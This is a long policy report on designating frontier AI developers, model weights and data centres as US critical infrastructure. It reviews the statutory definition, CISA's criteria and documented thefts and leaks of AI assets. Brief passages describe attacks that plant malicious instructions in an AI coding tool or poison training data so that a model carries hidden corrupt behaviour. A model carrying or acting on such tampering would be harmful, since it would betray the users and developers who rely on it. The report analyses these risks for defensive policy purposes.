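# Designating AI systems as critical infrastructure: the case for cybersecurity obligations on frontier model developers

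## Critical infrastructure status and what an AI developer has to protect

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply, hospitals and banks. The US federal government sorts these systems into 16 sectors, gives each sector a lead agency, and helps the owners, most of them private companies, defend them. AI is not one of the 16 sectors. In *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the President to add it.

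Much of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. Designation is the formal decision that a sector, a kind of facility or a named company counts as critical infrastructure. Supporters of designation want frontier developers to guard against theft and sabotage, including by foreign states. It is not obvious that designation would achieve this, because US law mostly separates critical infrastructure status from security obligations.

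### What the law covers

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, and the definition is now in 42 U.S.C. 5195c. It covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would do "debilitating" harm to national security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these.

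Virtual assets count, so a computer file can qualify in principle. But the test is what would happen if the asset stopped working or ceased to exist, and the wording doesn't cover copying.

The definition also leaves much to judgment, as early attempts to apply it showed. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's first national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants. Congress responded by requiring a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. In May 2021, that list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. Designating "AI" as critical infrastructure without specifying which companies and facilities the term covers would likely lead to the same problem.

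Presidents set the list of critical infrastructure sectors by directive. Each sector has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the overall effort.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
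| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

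The information technology sector already takes in software developers and service providers, so a frontier developer may have one foot in the system today.

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (NSM-22, 2024) set the current division of labour. It made CISA's director the national coordinator. Each sector's lead agency became its day-to-day federal contact and had to assess the sector's risks every two years, share intelligence and arrange technical help. The Secretary of Homeland Security recommends changes to the list of sectors, and the President decides. Biden also told CISA to list "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could cause nationwide damage, which let the government identify individual companies as well as whole industries. Owners kept primary responsibility for protecting their assets.

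NSM-22 appears to be still in force, but it could be changed or repealed. In March 2025 the White House, in Executive Order 14239, ordered a review of all critical infrastructure policy within 180 days. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no published result. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which followed in June, neither repeals nor mentions the memorandum. The administration's position is mixed. The strategy promises simpler governance across the sectors, fewer advisory bodies and less regulation, but it also sets the goal of denying adversaries the know-how behind advanced American technologies, which is close to what supporters of AI designation want. The lead agencies would keep their roles if NSM-22 were repealed, because Congress put those roles into statute in the defence authorisation act for 2021.

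### Designation brings help, and other laws bring duties

In the 2001 act, Congress made it national policy that government and private owners protect critical infrastructure in partnership, and the system still largely works that way. The news site CyberScoop reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that a newly designated industry could expect help responding to incidents and keeping operations going, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Agencies would also give the industry higher priority when spending limited resources, but none of this requires a company to protect anything.

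Binding rules have usually come from sector regulators rather than from critical infrastructure status itself, often after something went wrong. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 gave the Transportation Security Administration power over pipeline security, but for years the agency preferred voluntary standards. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency issued binding directives that required operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirements for nuclear plants were strongly influenced by the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

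The chemical industry remained designated as critical infrastructure even after its compulsory security rules expired. Until July 2023, CISA ran a programme of compulsory anti-terrorism standards for chemical facilities. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate did not take up the bill and the programme lapsed. CISA's inspectors could still visit facilities and give advice, but they could no longer require security measures.

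Biden wanted minimum security requirements in every sector, but through NSM-22 he could only direct agencies to use their existing powers and, where those fell short, to draft a request to Congress. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a partial exception, in which Congress directed CISA to require incident reporting across all sectors. Designation alone would therefore give a frontier developer access to assistance and might make later regulation easier, but a duty to protect its models would need a separate legal basis.

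The value of the assistance is also uncertain. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the council framework that had let companies and agencies discuss weaknesses in confidence. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began work in July 2026 under CISA, which manages it and appoints its members, CyberScoop reported. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told the same outlet that the new programme lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which would be much quicker for an AI developer than creating a seventeenth sector. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, said it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would improve on what it replaced, and that the existing sectors were "all over the place" in how they function.

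CISA has shrunk. The administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting its full-time posts from 3,294 to 2,324, and press reports in spring 2025 said departures could reach a third of the workforce. In *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October that the agency had given itself a year to review its services as it rebuilds. The most useful thing CISA could offer a frontier developer that already has a well-paid security team is probably intelligence about foreign hackers, which no company can collect on the scale a government can.

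### What a frontier developer holds

A language model starts as an architecture, a plan of mathematical operations with a vast number of adjustable values. During training, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text through this structure and repeatedly adjust the values to improve the model's predictions. The final values, called the model weights, are numbers stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model.

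Around the weights lie the other things a developer has to look after:

- **Algorithmic insights**, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. They sit in code, in documents and in people's heads.
- **Training data**, some of it licensed or made in-house, much of it gathered from the public internet.
- **The service**, through which customers send requests to the model and get answers back.
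- **Data centres**, which the developer may own or rent from a cloud company, and which hold the specialised chips for training and running models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would define the sector even more broadly, to include chip design and manufacturing. Most frontier developers have little control over that part of the supply chain, so a rule for developers cannot do much about it.

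A thief would generally want the weights most. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why. Building an equivalent model legitimately requires computing power, data and algorithmic insights, and the weights are the product of all three. A thief who has the weights needs only computers and the architecture to run the model, and a skilled person may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

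Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and costs at the frontier have risen since. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts the cost of developing a model's weights in the billions of dollars, counting data and algorithms as well as computing.

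The theft of a model's weights does more than financial harm. When customers use a model through the developer's service, their requests pass through machines the developer controls, so the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A thief with the weights can run the model on other machines without those controls, and no one can recall the copy. For the same reason, RAND saw no point in guarding copies of open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

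The other holdings are less attractive to steal, or harder to defend, or both. Much training data comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Algorithmic insights are valuable and would help a thief build the next model as well as the current one, but the thief would still have to pay for the training. These insights are also very hard to contain, because many researchers and engineers need to know the details of an architecture to do their jobs, and any of them can take that knowledge with them when they leave.

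The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, too much for anyone to memorise. RAND regarded this size as an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice and block. The advantage is smaller against physical theft than against theft over a network, since a few terabytes fit on a portable drive. Most staff and nearly all customers can use a model without reading its weights, so a developer can put the files behind an interface that returns only answers. Proposals for AI security tend to begin with the weights mainly because they are the most valuable target and among the easier ones to defend.

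### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality, one of the three aims of security work, means keeping information from people who are not authorized to have it. In AI, the clearest failure of confidentiality is the theft of model weights.

Integrity means that nobody tampers with a system. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. The product had 964,000 installations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the instructions failed to run only because the attacker had made a syntax error. An attacker could also tamper with a model itself by planting corrupt material in its training data. The damage might go unnoticed for a long time, since the model could behave normally in most respects.

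Availability means that services keep running. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. CyberScoop reported disruption to critical internet services, and it counts drone strikes on Amazon's facilities among the past year's warnings.

These aims can conflict. A model on a computer with no outside connection would be very hard to steal, but customers who expect online access at any hour could not use it. The proposals also differ in which aims they serve. RAND limited its study to the theft of weights, though it acknowledged that integrity and availability also matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation is concerned with all three and discusses power lines and fibre-optic cables at length. A rule that protects weights from spies does not protect a data centre from drones. The statutory phrase "incapacity or destruction" fits the loss of a data centre much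 better than the theft of a file.

### The decisions in order

An official judging a proposal to designate frontier AI as critical infrastructure must first decide whether it qualifies, under a definition that Congress wrote with terrorism in mind and under the four-part test that CISA has proposed for new sectors. The official must then assess who is trying to get into frontier developers' systems and how, and estimate what is at stake. A theft that ends a developer's commercial lead calls for a different response from one that gives a hostile state a new means of attack.

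No one can say how much security is enough before then. RAND's scale runs from security level 1 (SL1), which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top operations of the most capable states. The date for reaching a level matters as much as the level itself, since strong defences take time to build and the models will keep advancing in the meantime. The official then has to choose an existing or new law that can bind the developers in question, and weigh the expense and delay against the harm avoided. Last, somebody has to check that the developer has complied, which will require access to some of the most closely guarded systems in the industry.

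## Testing whether frontier AI meets the definition of critical infrastructure

Some parts of the AI industry probably meet the definition, but not the parts that supporters of cybersecurity obligations most want to protect. Data centres fit it well. The model services that run in them fit if enough of the country depends on them, but there is less evidence of this than advocates suggest. Model weights fit badly because the main fear is that somebody will copy them.

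### CISA's four criteria

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress ordered a review of the list of sectors. CISA used the review to propose a way of judging new candidates, in an appendix to the report that the Department of Homeland Security (2021) sent to President Biden. The appendix has five guiding questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation merged the first two, which leaves four criteria:

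1. The candidate is a coherent collection of assets, systems or networks that provides common functions to the economy, government or society.
2. Its disruption could do debilitating harm to security, economic security, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules, policies and agencies do not fully deal with its risks.
4. The companies and agencies concerned need a standing partnership beyond the arrangements they already have.

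The second criterion closely follows the statute, so it matters most legally. The others mainly concern whether a separate sector would be useful. A system can meet the legal definition without needing its own sector, because an existing one may already cover it.

CISA set no threshold for how many people would have to lose a service, or for how long, before the harm counted as debilitating. It described the process as a deliberation, "not a fixed algorithm", in which its analysts would gather the data and the interested agencies and companies would work towards a shared answer to each question. If every answer is yes, CISA's method calls for recommending designation. Under the statute, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, the President then has 180 days to review the Secretary of Homeland Security's recommendation and revise the list "as appropriate".

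### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation would define the sector as having four parts: the developers and their models, including the weights; the data centres; the design and manufacture of AI chips; and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It would also include power lines and fibre-optic links that specifically serve AI facilities.

This is broad, but so are existing sectors such as transportation systems, which covers both airlines and pipelines. Overlap is more awkward, because software developers already fall partly within the information technology sector and network links within communications. A new sector would have to take members from those sectors or share them.

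The group first points to concentration to argue that disruption would be debilitating. A handful of companies build the foundation models, the large general-purpose models underlying other companies' products, and train them on much of the same data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, calls this an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and can all go wrong at once. An attacker who corrupted one foundation model might reach every product built on it.

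The group then describes how a failure could spread from one sector to another. Suppose an attacker damages the large power transformers that feed a cluster of data centres. Replacements can take months or years to arrive, and most AI data centres have backup power only for short interruptions. The AI services running there would stop, as would the work that customers in banking, health care or government were using them for. A cut in the fibre-optic cables would have the same effect, even if the site still had power.

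Data centres can also destabilise a region's power supply if many of them disconnect from the grid at once during a disturbance, because demand suddenly drops. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes data centres unexpectedly dropping off the grids of the eastern United States and Texas, which led to changes in how grid operators model and monitor such large users.

Some disruptions on the group's list would not hurt the public. The group warns that losing 0.1 per cent of the data packets on a data centre's internal network can stall model training. A stall delays the developer and costs it money, but customers can keep using existing models. The case for debilitating harm depends on a hospital or utility losing an AI service it cannot manage without.

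### How strong the evidence of dependence is

Most of the evidence from Americans for Responsible Innovation measures AI adoption. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 per cent of federal employees and 51 per cent of state and local employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Federal AI contracts grew by almost 150 per cent in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of chief operating officers whose companies had AI-powered cybersecurity management rose from 17 to 55 per cent.

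None of these figures shows what would happen if the AI stopped working. An official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write them without one. In a footnote, the group also cites contrary evidence from a 2025 MIT study, in which 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated enterprise-grade generative AI tools but only 5 per cent had put them into production. Use has certainly grown since, but the study shows that organisations can be interested in these tools without relying on them.

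Much of the AI in these examples has little to do with frontier developers. The group points out that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, that grid operators have long used machine learning to analyse sensor data, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to predict flight delays. Banks had such systems before anyone sold access to a large language model. If a frontier developer's service failed, most of these older systems would probably keep working.

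The military examples are stronger. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's AI system, the Maven Smart System, a permanent programme with its own budget line, and the American Security Project reports that US forces used AI for real-time targeting in operations in Iran. The think tank also counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security. That is much closer to dependence, although the count does not show how many of these uses rely on a frontier model or have a fallback. The think tank's claim that 60 per cent of infrastructure operators have adopted AI is weaker support than it looks, because the article it cites for the figure is headlined "Safety-critical industries wary about using AI for cybersecurity".

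The trend favours the advocates. In October 2024, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described operators who "seek to integrate" new AI systems. In December 2026, *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, said that critical infrastructure sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. Use will probably turn into dependence this way, because a utility that has let its experienced operators go cannot easily return to manual control.

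They also point out that the harm from a failure depends on what the AI does. A faulty model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a water utility might cut off the water supply.

It is still unclear how much operators depend on frontier AI. Kolasky wrote in *From Code to Concrete* that recent technology outages had shown the consequences of failure in digital infrastructure were "not well understood". An official could get better evidence by asking operators which functions would stop if a particular developer's service went down, how long they could cope, and whether they could switch to a competitor. A customer that has prepared to switch may be little affected by one company's outage. Switching would not help much if several models shared the same flaw from training on the same data, so the monoculture argument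 raises more concern about integrity than about availability.

### Weights, services and data centres

"AI" is too broad a category to assess clearly against CISA's criteria, so this section applies them separately to three things a government might designate.

| Criterion | Model weights | Running model service | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common functions | Weak. The files do nothing until somebody runs them. | Good. Many industries use the same few services. | Good. They supply computing for AI and much else. |
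| Debilitating disruption | Weak. A developer can restore lost files from a copy, and theft disrupts nothing. | Plausible and growing, but poorly measured. | Good, especially where a site also hosts ordinary cloud services. |
| Gap in existing frameworks | Good. No sector's arrangements deal specifically with weights. | Fair. The information technology sector may already cover the developer. | Good. Responsibility is split among several sectors. |
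| Benefit from coordination | Good. Developers need intelligence about foreign hackers. | Good. One outage can affect many industries. | Good. Operators depend on power, water and network companies. |

Model weights fit the practical criteria well but the legal one poorly. CISA's method requires a yes to every question, so a strong case for coordination cannot make up for a weak case on disruption.

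### Theft does not fit the legal definition

The statute's wording does not cover copying model weights, and neither does CISA's second criterion, which covers only "disruptions". Stealing a model's weights does not interrupt its service to customers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation lists weight theft among the threats that set AI apart from other sectors, but the harms it describes are that attackers could exploit the technology or build competing models. Those harms could be very serious without incapacitating anything.

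An attacker could try to delete a model's weights. Keeping copies in several places protects against this but makes theft easier, since each copy is another target. The American Security Project wants AI systems duplicated across sites so that service survives an attack, but this also increases the risk of theft because every site that runs a model needs its weights.

Supporters of designation who want to count the theft of model weights need an argument from national security. A hostile state could run a stolen model without the developer's safeguards and use it against the United States, perhaps to find weaknesses in power or water systems. If that is likely, the government has a good reason to protect the weights. But the statute requires the debilitating harm to come from the incapacity or destruction of "such systems and assets" themselves, and theft leaves the weights intact while the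 harm falls on something else.

The nuclear sector, which covers materials and waste as well as reactors, is a partial precedent. Someone who stole nuclear material could endanger the public without interrupting anyone's electricity supply. However, the sector's designation does not depend on this risk, because losing the reactors would matter too.

Frontier AI could qualify in a similar way. A developer would be designated because the country depends on its service, and the protection would extend to everything else the developer holds. The law on lead agencies would help, because their duties, as the Department of Homeland Security sets out, include recommending measures against the "destruction, compromise, and disruption" of systems and assets. Theft fits "compromise" much better than it fits "incapacity", so it could shape the government's advice after designation even though it is a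 poor reason to designate a developer.

Designation based on public dependence has a serious gap, because it would cover an unreleased model only if it applied to the whole company. A model that a developer has trained but not released has no customers, so its loss would interrupt no public service. But it may be the company's most capable model, and the one a foreign state would most like to steal.

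### Designating only data centres

The American Security Project avoids the difficulty of classifying models by leaving them out. In June 2026 it proposed making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge. Its aim is "continuity of compute", or keeping those facilities running through attacks and accidental failures. The proposal would limit the sector to the largest sites, using the threshold in Executive Order 14318 on data centre permits.

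Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026, which also reached Bahrain, show the threat to availability. The think tank calls them the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centres. There is also a fairly clear gap in oversight. Federal agencies' systems in commercial clouds have to meet the government's cloud security requirements, but most systems run by private infrastructure operators do not. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

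At a House hearing in spring 2026, which ClearanceJobs covered, Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current framework leaves unclear which agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of the US market.

The case for limiting the sector to *AI* data centres is less clear. A large cloud site may hold hospital records and payment systems alongside an AI model, and the public would probably notice the loss of the records and payments first. If dependence is the reason for designation, the argument applies at least as well to cloud computing in general. Biden did not make cloud computing a sector in 2024 either, and a commentary in CyberScoop criticised the omission at the time.

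Some in the security industry doubt that designating AI as critical infrastructure would do much. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that if agencies such as CISA lose capacity while data centres grow in importance, policymakers "trade substance for ceremony".

The proposed data centre sector would work well against drones and power cuts, but it would only partly address the theft of model weights. Better guards and background checks would make it harder to carry the weights out of a data centre or bribe a technician there. They would not stop a hacker who takes over the account of a researcher at the developer's head office, so a frontier developer could comply with all of the sector's rules and still have its weights stolen.

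### Protecting assets instead of sectors

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, objects to treating AI itself as critical infrastructure. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he told an airport security conference that AI is "generated and derived from" things that critical infrastructure provides. He considers the inputs to AI, such as data centres and communications networks, "probably critical". He wants CISA to focus less on classifying whole industries and more on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage.

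AI's dependence on other sectors is not a persuasive reason to exclude it, because the statute makes no exception for systems that depend on others. Banks depend on telecommunications, and telecommunications depend on electricity, yet all three belong to recognised sectors. Pendleton and colleagues also report that while AI needs power, water and networks, the people who run power grids, transport and networks increasingly need AI.

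Andersen's argument is stronger about specific assets. The government's early database included petting zoos because its category was too loose, and a sector that ranged from chip factories to chatbots could repeat the mistake. A short list could name the few developers and facilities whose loss would matter nationally. Biden's order to list systemically important entities took a similar approach. The new list was to replace a confidential one with around 500 entries, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024).

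His approach might even suit model weights better than he intends. GovCIO Media's examples of the systems CISA has in mind include health care databases, so software and data can count. If CISA considered the damage from an asset's compromise as well as from an outage, the weights of the most capable models would be strong candidates. Nobody would first have to decide whether AI is a sector, but the statutory definition would still be an obstacle if the listing depended on it.

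### Why space and the bioeconomy did not become sectors

Advocates of new sectors recently lost a similar argument. Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) reported that CISA's 2021 review had identified space and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological materials and processes) as possible additions, "depending on a review process". In April 2024, Biden kept the list at 16 sectors. According to Nextgov, a senior official told reporters that space was "really a part of so many different sectors" and that it made no sense at the time to separate it. The administration said it would return to the question. Officials thought the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

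The group argues that AI differs from the space industry in two ways. The Defense Department and the Federal Communications Commission already had authority over parts of the space industry, while no agency has comparable authority over AI's risks. AI also has weaknesses not found elsewhere, such as poisoned training data, stolen weights and the spread of one model's flaws into everything built on it.

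The argument about unusual weaknesses works fairly well against the bioeconomy precedent. It is relevant to CISA's third criterion because agencies may have no tools for attacks of a kind they have never handled.

The comparison with space is much weaker. The official's stated reason for not designating space was that it spans many sectors, and AI spans at least as many. The group's own examples from finance, energy, defence and government would support the same refusal. Space also had no regulator in overall charge. Sam Visner, who chaired the industry's centre for sharing information about threats to space systems, said there was "no single agency in charge", a remark that appears in The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *The Biden Administration Left Space Vulnerable to Cyberattack*. CSC 2.0, the successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, had argued that designating space would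 "close current gaps". Supporters of an AI sector now make much the same argument, but it did not get space designated.

The Cipher Brief blames the outcome on the procedure of the Federal Senior Leadership Council, the committee through which the lead agencies coordinate. The council works by consensus, and the piece argues that it could not agree on anything bold. It adds that much of the space industry was wary of designation because companies expected it to bring more regulation. If this account is right, AI could meet all four of CISA's criteria and still not be designated because one or two agencies objected.

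The list of critical infrastructure sectors may be open to revision again. President Trump's 2025 review of infrastructure policy covers Biden's memorandum, and Inside Cybersecurity reported interest in reconsidering the list, including the status of space.

### The dispute over who would lead

Matt Hayden, a former official, told CyberScoop that, at the very least, frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, through a new sector or an existing one such as information technology. Bob Kolasky, also a former official, expects the government to eventually designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators.

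Hayden also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. He had been through the same fight over space, where everyone in government had to agree on the primary agency before the paperwork could proceed. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have taken a larger part in AI policy under Trump, so CISA would have competition for the lead role.

The Department of Homeland Security also has criteria for choosing the lead agency, which should have technical expertise, enough of the industry's trust to receive sensitive information, and the resources to do the job. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already manages eight sectors and coordinates across the government. That is a good argument about coordination, but it does not show that CISA knows frontier models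 better than other agencies or that developers would trust it with sensitive information.

The White House has not treated CISA as the obvious agency to handle AI security. In October, Geller (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*) reported that CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. A month later, Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) quoted experts who feared that the task force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

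No public decision to designate AI models, developers or data centres had followed by early December 2026. Senior officials mostly talk about AI as something that infrastructure operators use. In September, Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted chief executives to monitor how their companies used AI.

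CISA may not hold Andersen's view under a new director. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, to lead the agency, and that the Senate scheduled a confirmation hearing for 19 November.

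## Establishing who steals from AI developers, and how

The best-proven theft from an AI developer was committed by a Google engineer who wanted to start his own company. Other people have obtained internal messages, business records and, in two cases, the weights of a model. American developers and the White House also accuse Chinese companies of copying models by sending them millions of questions. No court has found a foreign government responsible for any of these acts. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights from a closed frontier model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

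The evidence varies a great deal in quality:

| Case | What got out | Who took it | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Files on AI chips and data centre software | An employee | Conviction for theft, under appeal |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details from an internal staff forum | An outside hacker | Press report based on unnamed sources |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of the LLaMA model | Unknown | The files themselves, which spread online |
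| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | A customer's employee | The chief executive's admission |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Possibly recordings of executives' meetings | An engineer, according to prosecutors | Criminal complaint, which the engineer contests |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Business records and staff messages | A security startup | Accounts from both sides |
| Several US developers, reported in 2026 | Answers for use as training data | Chinese AI companies, according to the developers | Accusations by the developers and the US government |

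### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the charges in March 2024, describes how he evaded Google's software for detecting confidential data leaving its network. He pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them.

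Google had taken other standard precautions. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, it authenticated every device on its network, required two-factor login and logged transfers to services such as Dropbox. It also let only some employees access the most sensitive files, but Ding needed such files for his job.

The known size of the theft grew from more than 500 files in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the charges the U.S. Department of Justice brought in February 2025. The trade secrets alone ran to over 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. They covered the design of Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge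 over Amazon and Microsoft, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The department's description of the secrets doesn't mention model weights, so the files would have helped a competitor build the hardware and software for training a model, but not copy a finished one.

In June 2022, while Ding was copying the files, a startup in China offered him the post of chief technology officer. He spent five months in the country that winter raising money for it. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. One of its documents said that the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

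In December 2023, about 18 months after his first upload, Ding moved more files to another personal account, and Google started asking questions. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. Within days he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

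Google learned only then that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Security camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance while Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department said he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the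 government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. Chhabria found the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

At closing arguments, Ding's lawyers said that he had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Chhabria still found enough evidence of theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government.

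Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

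Some accounts still report the espionage verdict as if it stood. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reported the January conviction for espionage without adding that the judge had since overturned it. Anyone who cites the case as proof of Chinese state espionage is relying on the overturned part of the verdict.

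The Ding case is much better evidence about insiders. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still kept it up for about a year, and Google didn't question him until months after most of the uploads. A trained spy in the same job would probably have done better.

### Weights that leaked from outside the developer

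Model weights have leaked at least twice, both times after the developer shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the weights, and copies quickly spread. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended sharing the models with researchers. It published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, that July.

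The other leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The files contained a compressed version of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, with a watermark to help identify the copy.

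The evidence for both leaks is good, because anyone could download and run the files. But neither leak shows that someone can break into a developer and take its best model. Meta had intended to share LLaMA with many researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its older model fairly openly.

Frontier developers place copies of their weights with outsiders when they run models in a cloud company's data centres. Any duty to protect weights would need to cover every organisation that holds them.

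### Break-ins and a hidden recorder

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people who knew about the incident.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and appeared to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They may have been right about the hacker, but they made that judgement without the FBI, which was best placed to check it, and outsiders learned of the intrusion more than a year later.

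The forum contained no weights, but it was still a useful target because a thief who read enough of the discussions could pick up algorithmic insights, such as which methods had worked and which had failed. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, warned the board in a memo that OpenAI was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and said his security concerns were not the reason, which he disputed.

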